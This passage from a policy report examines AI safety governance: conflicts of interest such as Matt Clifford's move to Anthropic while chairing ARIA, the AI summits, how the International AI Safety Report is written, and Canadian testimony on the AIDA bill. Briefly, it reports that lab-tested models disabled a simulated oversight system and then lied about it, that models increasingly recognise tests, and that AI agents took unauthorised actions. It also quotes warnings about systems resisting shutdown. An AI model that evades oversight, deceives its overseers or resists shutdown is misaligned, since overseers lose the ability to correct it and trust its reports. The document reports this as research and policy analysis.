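Knowing where ordinary testers go next would help to settle this, but the well-documented moves are by more prominent people. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI as prime minister, has become an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. These cases are weak evidence about the testers, because a company hires a former prime minister for different reasons than it hires an engineer.

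### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford helped build much of the British government's AI policy before he went to work for a lab. He worked on the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and on the taskforce that became UK AISI. As Starmer's adviser, he devised the government's AI action plan, which led to a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. He gave up the advisory job in 2025 but remained chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, including AI research. He was appointed its first chair in July 2022.

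Clifford's appointment as Anthropic's managing director for international affairs became public on 2 September 2026. He would lead the company's work with governments outside North America as part of a 70-person policy team, according to The Stack's *UK’s ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He intended to remain chair of ARIA.

The government had already agreed to this. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science, innovation and technology committee, the science minister Chris McDonald (2026) wrote that officials had learned of the job on 31 July. They assessed whether they could manage any real or perceived conflict of interest, and in August agreed safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and nobody was to use information from his ARIA role to Anthropic's advantage.

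The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA also held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives handled those dealings behind an "ethical wall", and that Clifford neither took part in them nor saw them.

Onwurah was not satisfied. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter dated 4 September, she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and put four questions to the government:

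- How had it made sure that people could have confidence in ARIA's independence?
- What assessment had it carried out before agreeing that Clifford could keep the chair?
- What would prevent him from sharing commercially valuable information, intentionally or otherwise?
- Was there any conflict that it would consider too serious to manage through recusal, meaning that the person steps aside from particular decisions?

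Clifford decided to resign two days later and announced it on 7 September. According to The Next Web, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior members of Parliament had forced him out, while Clifford presented it as his own choice. Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that the business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November so that the government could look for a successor.

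The same day, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, also sent Reynolds six questions in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). Some repeated Onwurah's. Byrne also asked when Clifford had told the government about the job, whether officials had thought about how the arrangement would look, whether the government would publish its assessment, and whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy roles and technology companies. He complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

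In his reply to Onwurah on 18 September, McDonald dealt with part of both lists. He gave the dates and set out tighter terms for Clifford's last weeks. Clifford had to step aside from any decision that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly. ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company during that time and had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald also asked officials to look at how the department could handle conflicts better. But he did not publish the original assessment or say what kind of conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

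The criticism of Clifford is mainly about what he knows, and nobody has accused him of doing anything improper. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, argues that British start-ups will have to compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was meant to be their champion. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy raised a concern that matters more for catastrophic risk, which is that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position later, when it wants to argue for caution.

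Recusal does not help with that problem, because Clifford still had the knowledge he gained from working for two prime ministers, even though he was limited in what he could do at ARIA. The stricter terms also restricted ARIA itself, which had to forgo any new partnership with a leading lab for two months to keep him as chair.

The select committees had no power to dismiss Clifford, but they did not need it because the arrangement ended five days after it became public. A department had spent August agreeing safeguards in private.

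### Do ties predict views?

Who has paid someone is an unreliable guide to what they think. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 after a decade there and began to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this would affect Google, though he also said the company had acted responsibly. His job seems to have limited what he said while he held it, but he did not stay loyal to the industry's view afterwards. For a committee, a witness's present employer is therefore probably a better warning sign than a past one.

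Other former lab employees have been just as outspoken. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in early 2026 with a public letter about AI, bioweapons and wider global crises, according to Digital Watch's *AI safety leader quits Anthropic with global risk warning*. David Duvenaud, a professor at Vector who led a safety team at Anthropic before returning to Toronto, has since written about how people could gradually lose control of their societies to AI.

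These critics are not a fair sample of researchers who leave labs, because those who leave quietly do not make the news. Some also had a financial reason to stay quiet, since until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. Daniel Kokotajlo refused and became one of the company's best-known critics, but others presumably signed.

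A harder objection is that warnings about extinction may suit the labs. Balsillie told the industry committee that people who focus on existential harms are "buying into industry's gaslighting", because such talk distracts from mass surveillance and misinformation. If so, a former Google scientist's speech about extinction would not be evidence of independence.

A better test is whether the person supports rules that would burden the labs. In 2024, Hinton and Bengio both backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google and OpenAI opposed it. Hinton's support is hard to explain as a favour to Google, his former employer, or as a way of distracting legislators from regulating it.

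Lab experience may still affect which remedies people prefer. Someone who has spent years testing models at OpenAI will probably think of testing first when a minister asks what to do, and may be slower to suggest licensing or a ban. This can happen without bad faith, and a declaration of interests would not reveal it.

### Scarce experts and the rules for managing them

Very few people have trained a frontier model, and almost all of them did it at a lab. If UK AISI refused to hire them, it would have to test models with people who had never built one, and the labs would find it easier to dismiss the results. This is a good argument for letting people move, but a much weaker one for letting them hold two posts at once. UK AISI can use a former lab employee's knowledge without that person staying on the lab's payroll, and ARIA did not need its chair to be an Anthropic executive.

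The most complete remedy is to give up the financial interest. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded UK AISI and became its chair, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about US$4 billion at the start of 2023, and by spring 2026 its value was approaching US$900 billion. Hogarth told The New York Times that the choice was "expensive" but right. Governments can't count on many people doing the same.

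Waiting periods are meant to let inside knowledge go out of date. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that 14 months had passed since Sunak last had access to official information, and that he would not advise Anthropic on specific UK policy matters. It also said it was "hard to demonstrate" that everything he had known was obsolete. Much can change about AI models in 14 months, but knowledge of what officials fear and how they negotiate stays current for longer. Testers already accept lower pay to work at UK AISI, and a similar wait before they could return to a lab might stop them from joining.

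Such rules also need a way to deal with people who break them. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a British watchdog, said the Cabinet Office should explore sanctions for breaches of the rules on jobs after government, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). The commission also wanted it to be easier for the public to see who was trying to influence ministers and senior officials.

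Disclosure is less burdensome than the other remedies and does not keep anyone out of a job. In August 2026 the government's Sovereign AI fund published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), about its new managing partner. According to the document, she was selected through a five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates, and ministers played no part in the decision. That same month, officials elsewhere in government were agreeing the terms on which Clifford could both work for Anthropic and chair ARIA, but Parliament did not learn of the terms until September.

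## Summits, expert reports and training for policymakers

Convening means bringing experts, companies and officials together to reach a shared view. Summits are its largest form, while expert reports, roundtables and courses for civil servants serve a similar purpose on a smaller scale. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Matt Clifford, one of Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the summit, helped decide which AI companies would meet the prime minister. He joined Anthropic three years later.

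The host of such a process chooses a question and then the guests. Someone drafts a text, others have to agree to it, and someone receives it. A risk can be added or dropped at each stage, often without any argument about whether it matters. For example, it may fall outside the host's question, or come up in discussion but be left out of the final agreement.

### Bletchley Park

The British government chose to focus the summit on how to deal with risks from frontier AI. Its plans, published in September (UK government, 2023), included discussing how the labs could put safety measures into practice. That month Clifford and his fellow representative, Jonathan Black, began talks with other countries and leading labs, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The labs therefore had an opportunity to influence the agenda as early as foreign governments did.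 The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a roundtable for civil society groups.

Clifford planned for about 100 guests, split roughly between ministers, company bosses, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry bodies, 27 governments besides Britain's and seven multilateral organisations. It includes Mila and the Alan Turing Institute but not Vector or Amii. Half of the industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

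More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. The signatories objected to a "closed door event" that concentrated on speculative existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted more attention to people who lose a job or a loan because of an algorithm. Amnesty International UK likewise argued that the agenda favoured the technology industry.

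The guest list supports only part of this complaint. Companies were not the largest group, and the list included the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed the complaint even though they were invited. But the list included no trade union, which is hard to defend at a meeting about a technology that could change most people's jobs.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) gives the best account of what happened inside the summit. It records Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, answering MPs' questions a week later. The first day had roundtables on misuse and on harms to society. Researchers from the new AI Safety Institute opened each one with a presentation, and in one they showed a present harm, a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed to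 be working class.

The second day had a separate invitation list. Sunak chaired a session for "like-minded" countries and nine AI developers, who agreed that governments should test new models for the most extreme risks before release. The agreement did not cover bias, which had been a topic on the first day. The critics had a stronger case about the summit's results than about its attendance. The government could reply that existing law covered discrimination, whereas companies lacked the secret knowledge needed to test models for the risk of a biological attack.

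China attended the first day and a parallel meeting of ministers on the second, but not the session on testing. Clifford said this was because Chinese AI companies had no customers abroad and Western ones had none in China. That reasoning has since become less convincing, as by July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart thought a Chinese model, Kimi K3, was worth a joint assessment.

MPs had to ask for details afterwards. Dawn Butler asked whether the committee could see the institute's presentations, and Mian promised to come back with an answer. In January 2024, Andrew Western asked for the names of the people who had attended. According to the answer reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), a more detailed list would follow once officials had dealt with data protection rules.

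### How the International AI Safety Report is made

In the parallel meeting, ministers agreed to support a report on the state of the science of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Mian told the committee that officials had got to know Bengio through the advisory board of the taskforce that became UK AISI. UK AISI then hosted the report's secretariat. Bengio would have been a strong candidate anyway, but he already had a working relationship with the institute that would help him produce the report.

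The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report, which give the chair the final say on its scope, writers and wording. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The report must explain where experts disagree and why, and it may not recommend policies.

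The UK government modelled Bengio's report partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, so a country can hold up a sentence it dislikes, but no government has that power over Bengio's report. A country would therefore struggle to get a risk removed from the text for political reasons, though the report also depends heavily on one scientist's judgement.

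Clifford had told MPs that the panel would consist largely of academics from outside government, without big commercial interests. But only four of the 31 members in the July 2025 list published in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* appear as professors or academics, though several others ran research bodies. Many were officials, and Japan's nominee was the chief technology officer of Sony. The panel's makeup matters less than the IPCC's because the panel only advises.

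The secretariat influences the report less visibly, by advising the chair on whom to appoint as writers, collecting the panel's comments, coordinating the edits and suggesting ways to make the text suitable for policymakers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists nine members of the secretariat from UK AISI and five from Mila. Mila also supplied one of the core writers and the chair's scientific adviser. The Alan Turing Institute had a researcher in the writing group and reviewed a draft. Two Vector scientists contributed, David Duvenaud as a writer and Geoffrey Hinton as a senior adviser, though the report lists both under the University of Toronto.

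The report is probably the clearest case of a Canadian research institute helping to bring catastrophic risk to governments' attention. It also shows how closely the institutes are linked, since a British government body and a publicly funded Canadian one share its administration and the British Crown owns the copyright. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host.

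The 2026 edition lists 18 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The writers consider their comments and use them "where appropriate", so the labs cannot insist on a change. The labs influence the report more by producing much of the evidence it reviews.

The chair's side made the biggest change to the range of risks covered. The first full edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as more extreme dangers. The second, in February 2026, dropped those four topics and focused on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the change followed extensive consultation. He argued that careful analysis was most valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of a new United Nations panel.

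Bengio also co-chairs that panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report came out in July 2026 and covered seven areas, including human rights, child safety and the economy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings and do not have to endorse every point, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026). The topics that Bengio cut are therefore still covered elsewhere, but a legislator who received only the International AI Safety Report could now conclude that scientists were not very worried about biased AI.

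The United States, which had a Commerce Department lawyer on the panel in July 2025, is also missing from the countries named in the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts and declined to back the final version. Under IPCC rules, such an objection might have delayed the report or changed its text. Here the report lost some political weight, which matters because most of the leading labs are American.

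### Biological risk and loss of control in the 2026 edition

On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues distinguish models' knowledge from what an attacker could do with their help. The evidence that models have relevant knowledge is strong. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

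The evidence about practical help is weaker. The best way to measure such help is an uplift study, which compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Because working on a real weapon could be illegal or dangerous, researchers usually give volunteers harmless tasks that need similar skills. A study Anthropic published in 2025 found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they used small samples and weaker models. An attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that the overall increase in risk remains very uncertain.

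They also describe possible defences and their weaknesses. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders, and developers could leave data on dangerous pathogens out of training. But safeguards are easier to remove from models that anyone can download, and one survey found that only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards. This is close to the list of options that Pielke's honest broker would give a committee, but it does not compare the costs of particular laws.

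Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. They break it into three conditions:

- The system must be capable of undermining human control.
- It must have a tendency to use those capabilities in harmful ways.
- People must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

In laboratory tests, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, mainly because they could not carry out long plans reliably.

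The disagreement among experts appears in the main text, where busy readers are more likely to see it than in a footnote. Some experts consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio, the chair, has warned publicly about catastrophe for years, so this restraint suggests that the process limits him in practice, even though he formally has the final say.

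The report's evidence predates December 2025, so it leaves out the unauthorised actions by AI agents that UK AISI disclosed in August 2026. Aaron Bell, an MP, had asked at the 2023 hearing whether such a report would be "instantly outdated". Bengio's team responded to this problem by publishing two short updates in 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), described the new safeguards against biological misuse about three months before the full edition came out. Legislators who use the annual report still need to ask what has changed since its cut-off date.

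### A letter to a committee chair

Kyle (2025) sent the first full edition to Chi Onwurah, chair of the science, innovation and technology committee, on the day it was published, 29 January 2025, and promised to put the report and his letter in the libraries of both Houses of the British Parliament. This is an unusually clear record of an expert report passing from scientists to a minister and then to a legislature.

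Kyle's covering letter was much less informative than the report. He began with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth, then described who had written the report and said that people would enjoy AI's benefits safely only if its risks were "appropriately managed". He did not mention biological weapons, loss of control or any other specific danger, and he did not ask the committee to do anything. The Canadian minister's briefing note similarly lacked detail.

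The letter proves that Onwurah received the whole report, so Kyle hid nothing from her, but it doesn't prove that the report had any influence. A member who read only the letter would have learned that scientists had agreed on something important, but not what it was.

Panel members also bring the findings into national politics, because their job includes promoting them at home. Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe of the state research funder, described himself as a conduit for the country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025). Canada's member was Mona Nemer, the government's chief science adviser. People in such posts mainly advise ministers, so even then the findings usually pass through a government before they reach a legislature.

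### From Seoul to New Delhi

Clifford told MPs in 2023 that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two events as AI safety summits. The Seoul summit in May 2024 mostly fitted that description, though the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Bengio presented an interim version of his report, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and governments agreed to link their safety institutes.

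France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote French technology, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios (2025). Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the event a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Campaigners had also called the Bletchley summit a "missed opportunity", though for nearly the opposite reason.

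A commentary in The Straits Times blamed American pressure for pushing talk of risk into side rooms, but accepted that France had set the overall tone. France's role is easier to document, since it chose the title, speakers and themes, and had its own AI companies to promote. Bengio's full report had come out less than two weeks earlier to inform the summit, so the leaders in Paris had evidence about catastrophic risk available to them.

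India went further with its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A few days later, Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that Bletchley had been "a very insular, elite conversation" in which about 250 people discussed "super long-term risk" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He said the summit in India brought together 250,000 people, including faith leaders, and that they talked about child safety, violence against women and girls, and small AI models that poor people could run on their own devices. He thought this shift was helpful.

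Narayan's criticism of the Bletchley summit was unfair, because its first day had included bias and other harms to society. He was right that a much wider range of people could speak in New Delhi, and unions and campaigners had asked for something like that in 2023. But a gathering of 250,000 people is too large to be a good place to negotiate what labs must let governments test.

Narayan, who had written one of the forewords to the report's second edition, launched it with Bengio in New Delhi. Bengio had narrowed the report to dangers from the most advanced AI systems just as the summits turned to adoption and everyday harms. The report still covered catastrophic risk, but the subject had become much less prominent on the agenda of the politicians it was written for.

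Other meetings have since competed for leaders' attention. In the summer of 2026, the G7 group of rich democracies invited heads of frontier labs to join its leaders at Évian, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and China prepared its own conference in Shanghai, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Having several hosts means that a risk left off one agenda can appear on another, but also that a lab or government can favor whichever meeting requires the least of it.

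### The network of safety institutes

The agreement in Seoul led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which its members launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The network described them as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), and their main shared work is on how to test AI models.

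In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as a sign of its long-term priorities. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) emphasised the removal of the word. The network was following two of its most important members, the British and American institutes, which had already dropped "safety" from their names that year.

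The new name describes the network's work fairly well. Members met in Seoul in 2026 alongside a large machine learning conference, with industry leaders and civil society groups present, and completed their first guide to best practice. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer, and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records.

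A legislator is unlikely to read such a guide but could benefit from it. If British and Canadian testers measure a model's hacking skill in the same way, a Canadian committee can use a British result, and a company will find it harder to dismiss one result by pointing to another. However, the guide covers how to test and leaves each government to decide which dangers to test for, so an institute could follow it fully without ever testing for loss of control.

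Individual members also publish short papers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start by identifying which decision a test will inform, who will make that decision and what result would change it. Legislatures would benefit a lot if evaluators followed this advice and counted legislators among the decision-makers.

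### Office hours, roundtables and guidance

Mila and CIFAR work with Canadian policymakers on a much smaller scale. Their joint programme, AI Insights for Policymakers, lets officials ask researchers questions during office hours or ask a group of experts whether a draft policy would work in practice. In 2018 and 2019 CIFAR also supported workshops with the Brookfield Institute, a policy centre in Toronto, where policy staff considered how AI might affect their fields.

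Policymakers bring their own questions to the office hours. This suits a department that needs to know whether a proposed rule makes technical sense, but it is less likely to reveal a danger that nobody in the department has thought about. Influence is easier to measure when a session tests a draft policy, because an evaluator could compare the draft before and after. Attendance figures or participant satisfaction would show only that the programme was popular.

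Vector's joint projects with sponsors and policymakers are a good way to find out whether a rule would be practical for a bank or a hospital. Their value for work on catastrophic risk would depend on whether the participants included someone who had studied it.

The Alan Turing Institute has reached officials mainly through written guidance. In 2019 it published *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, by its researcher David Leslie, and the British government adopted it as guidance for the public sector. Leslie asked teams that design or use AI systems in public services to consider fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. The institute later turned the approach into a series of workbooks for civil servants.

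Leslie treated safety as a matter of accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. These are the right concerns for a council that wants software to help assess benefit claims and could do little about biological weapons. But an official who learned about "AI safety" from the Turing Institute in 2019 would have quite different dangers in mind from one who learned about it from Bengio's report in 2026, and the two could discuss it without noticing the difference.

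## What institute researchers told Canada's Parliament

Some Canadian AI researchers advised the government before it wrote the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), and several testified to the MPs considering changes to the bill. Parliament never passed AIDA, but the transcripts show which risks the researchers raised and whether they were speaking for an institute.

### The bill and the council that prompted it

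François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, introduced AIDA in June 2022 as the last part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced Canada's privacy law for businesses. A company responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to assess the risk that it would cause harm or give biased results, reduce that risk, monitor the system and publish a plain description of it. The minister could have ordered the company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines could have reached C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

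The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. It defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. This definition didn't exclude catastrophic risks, since an epidemic injures many individuals. But the bill didn't specifically require a company to check whether its model could help someone start an epidemic.

The best account of the bill's origins comes from Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal MP who was defending it. He told the House of Commons industry committee in December 2023 that the bill "was initiated due to recommendations from the minister's AI advisory committee" (*Evidence of meeting #102 for Industry, Science and Technology*). Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, co-chaired the advisory committee. If Turnbull was right, a scientist from a national institute helped lead the group whose advice led to Canada's first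 AI bill.

Turnbull had a reason to stress the bill's expert origins, however, and he did not say what the council had recommended. He described its members as industry experts and said a Facebook whistle-blower's disclosures were also part of the background. The bill came out five months before ChatGPT, and by 2024 Bengio was asking MPs to add provisions to it on the most dangerous systems.

Turnbull's list of more than 300 consultations included institutes, but he did not say how many took place before the government introduced the bill. He noted that some witnesses approved of introducing a framework first and consulting afterwards. Ana Brandusescu, the McGill University researcher who had traced public AI funding, told the same meeting there had been a year and a half of "almost no public consultation".

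### Two consecutive meetings

MPs propose witnesses to a Canadian committee, and the clerk invites them. Each witness usually gets five minutes for an opening statement on a subject they choose. MPs then take turns asking questions, which determine the subject for the rest of the hour. The committee lists each witness either with an organisation or "as an individual", which means the witness speaks for nobody else.

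In early 2024 the industry committee heard from a Vector researcher at one meeting, and from Mila's and CIFAR's representatives at the next.

Nicolas Papernot, who studies privacy and security in machine learning, testified first. According to the House of Commons industry committee's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he appeared as an individual, although his job title included Vector. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative, asked whether the bill was adequate. Papernot replied that it was not in its current form and that more people needed to be consulted.

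Papernot was most concerned about systems that nobody could explain. A company might give a convincing reason for an AI system's prediction, even if that reason had little to do with how the system reached it, and use it to claim that the system was unbiased. He compared this to greenwashing. He wanted AI developers to have something like the aerospace industry's process for reporting errors, so that engineers could fix them and legislators could respond. Such a process could also serve as a defence against catastrophe, although he did not present it as one, because minor incidents may be the only warning of a major one.

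The House of Commons industry committee also asked Papernot about financial markets and whether the bill protected women from faked images. He said he had no expertise in financial markets, and on faked images he suggested asking the people affected. His answers were honest, but the exchange shows how much of an expert's time can go to questions that someone else should answer.

At the next meeting, on 5 February, Bengio spoke for Mila and put the most extreme risks first. He told MPs that AI might surpass human abilities within two decades, and possibly within a few years. He broadly supported AIDA and thought an imperfect law was better than a long delay, but he warned that enforcement was about two years away under the current approach. He asked for three main changes:

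- Developers of the most capable systems should have to register them with the government and report their safety measures as soon as the bill passed.
- The high-impact categories should include threats to national security and society, such as systems that could help design weapons, deceive people or copy themselves against instructions.
- Developers should have to demonstrate safety before they finished training a system, and again before they released it.

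A regulator could later use the register to set conditions for permits. Bengio wanted companies that spent billions on these systems to bear the cost of showing that the systems were safe.

According to openparliament.ca, Bengio also proposed deciding which systems to register by the amount of computing they used, starting at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. (The transcript has "operations per second", but the American threshold counted the total used in training.) A regulator could adjust the figure as the science changed. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but officials can check it before anyone knows what a model can do, and the threshold would have exempted almost every Canadian company that used AI from registering.

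Elissa Strome, who ran the national AI strategy at CIFAR, spoke for her organisation at the same meeting and asked for flexible rules, cooperation with allied countries and more public investment, above all in computing. According to openparliament.ca, she said Canadian academics "literally don't have access" to the computers they would need to examine advanced systems for weaknesses. She also noted that Canada had fallen from 15th to 23rd in an international ranking of AI infrastructure.

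Strome's request would have helped both safety research and the researchers CIFAR supports. The argument is sound, because outsiders can't test a large model without large computers. But when an institute argues for safety and its own funding together, an MP can't easily tell which concern prompted the request.

Brad Vis, a Conservative, told the witnesses that he was thinking about his one-year-old daughter and doubted that any regulation could stop what was coming. Strome cited China's presence at the Bletchley Park summit as grounds for optimism. Bengio agreed with Vis that nobody could guarantee safety but thought it would be foolish not to try to improve the odds.

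### Where the researchers disagreed

Bengio, Mila's founder, and Papernot, a Vector professor, both wanted regulation and thought the bill needed improvement. They differed mainly over timing. Bengio wanted Parliament to act quickly and let regulators fill in the details, while Papernot wanted more consultation. MPs who hoped to pass the bill and those who hoped to delay it could therefore both quote an institute researcher.

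Their testimony also helps show whether public money keeps researchers quiet. Papernot, who held a federally funded research chair, told MPs that the government's bill was inadequate. Bengio said it would be healthier if the AI regulator did not sit under a single ministry, even though that ministry funded Mila. Nine days later, the committee heard a complaint that he was one of the ministry's "champions", which is hard to reconcile with what he had said. Bengio was a full professor with little to fear, but Papernot was still an assistant professor, a rank that usually comes before tenure.

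Bengio also said that the government would take a long time to learn how to identify dangerous systems, and that it should work with outside organisations that already had the expertise, most of which were American. Canada set up its own safety institute nine months later, and it relies partly on academics, as he had suggested.

### Warnings from outside the institutes

MPs had already heard about catastrophic risk from two people who held no post at a national institute. One of them, Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the AI safety consulting firm Gladstone AI, testified in December 2023. ITBusiness.ca's *AI systems with WMD power will be here soon* reports that he expected AI systems to have power equivalent to weapons of mass destruction in as little as two years. He also warned that advanced systems might become uncontrollable and resist being shut down.

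Harris wanted AIDA to ban systems above a set level of computing power until their developers proved that the systems lacked certain dangerous capabilities. He also wanted it to cover the research stage, when a foreign state might steal a model, and the release of dangerous models as free public downloads. He still considered the bill "significantly better than nothing".

His timing was too pessimistic if he meant that mass-casualty attacks would follow within two years. His prediction looks more accurate as a forecast of developers' concerns, since several added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025.

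Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), testified in January 2024. In his opening statement, reproduced in AIGS Canada's *“Canada’s on us” L’Allié delivers moving oral testimony on Bill C-27*, he warned that a system smarter than people could design weapons for whoever controlled it, or could come to treat people as a threat, in which case nobody could stop it. He called for a central AI agency, safety research, international talks and a national debate as well as legislation.

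Tessari L'Allié told MPs that engineers at frontier labs had estimated a 5% to 10% chance of human-level AI in 2024. It did not arrive that year, which was the likely outcome even by that estimate. A bigger problem was that MPs could not check the estimate. Harris also relied on private conversations with lab researchers. Legislators could therefore hear about loss of control without a national institute's help, but much of what they heard still came from the labs, through a different intermediary.

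Other witnesses questioned the bill's focus. Bianca Wylie of Digital Public argued that large technology companies controlled the infrastructure that all AI depended on, and that a bill about "artificial intelligence" in general did not fit how the industry or existing law worked. According to an MP's summary of her testimony, Gillian Hadfield, who chaired the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, thought the bill did a lot about harm to individuals but too little about harm to whole systems, such as financial markets.

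| Witness | Organisation and capacity | Funding visible from the title | Main risk raised | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila, for the institute | None | Dangerous capabilities in the most advanced systems | Pass the bill quickly and register those systems |
| Elissa Strome | CIFAR, for the organisation | Federal AI strategy | Advanced systems that Canadians cannot examine | Computing power and international cooperation |
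| Nicolas Papernot | Vector, as an individual | Federally funded chair | Systems that nobody can explain, and loss of privacy | More consultation and a process for reporting errors |
| Gillian Hadfield | Schwartz Reisman Institute | None | Harm to markets and other systems | Cover systemic harm |
| Bianca Wylie | Digital Public | None | Dependence on large technology companies | Start again with public engagement |
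| Jérémie Harris | Gladstone AI | None | AI-enabled weapons and loss of control | Ban the largest systems until developers prove them safe |
| Wyatt Tessari L'Allié | AI Governance and Safety Canada | None | AI-enabled weapons and loss of control | Pass the bill, create an AI agency and lead global talks |

The funding column is nearly empty because job titles rarely reveal funders and the opening statements added little. Bengio mentioned his government advisory role but none of Mila's funders, and Tessari L'Allié called his organisation a non-profit without naming its donors.

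Bengio's requests were close to those of Harris and Tessari L'Allié. All three wanted the law to cover future systems as well as existing ones, and Bengio and Harris both wanted it to apply during development and to use a computing threshold. Bengio brought scientific standing and proposed a milder first step, a register, which is easier for a government to accept than a ban.

### What reached the amendments

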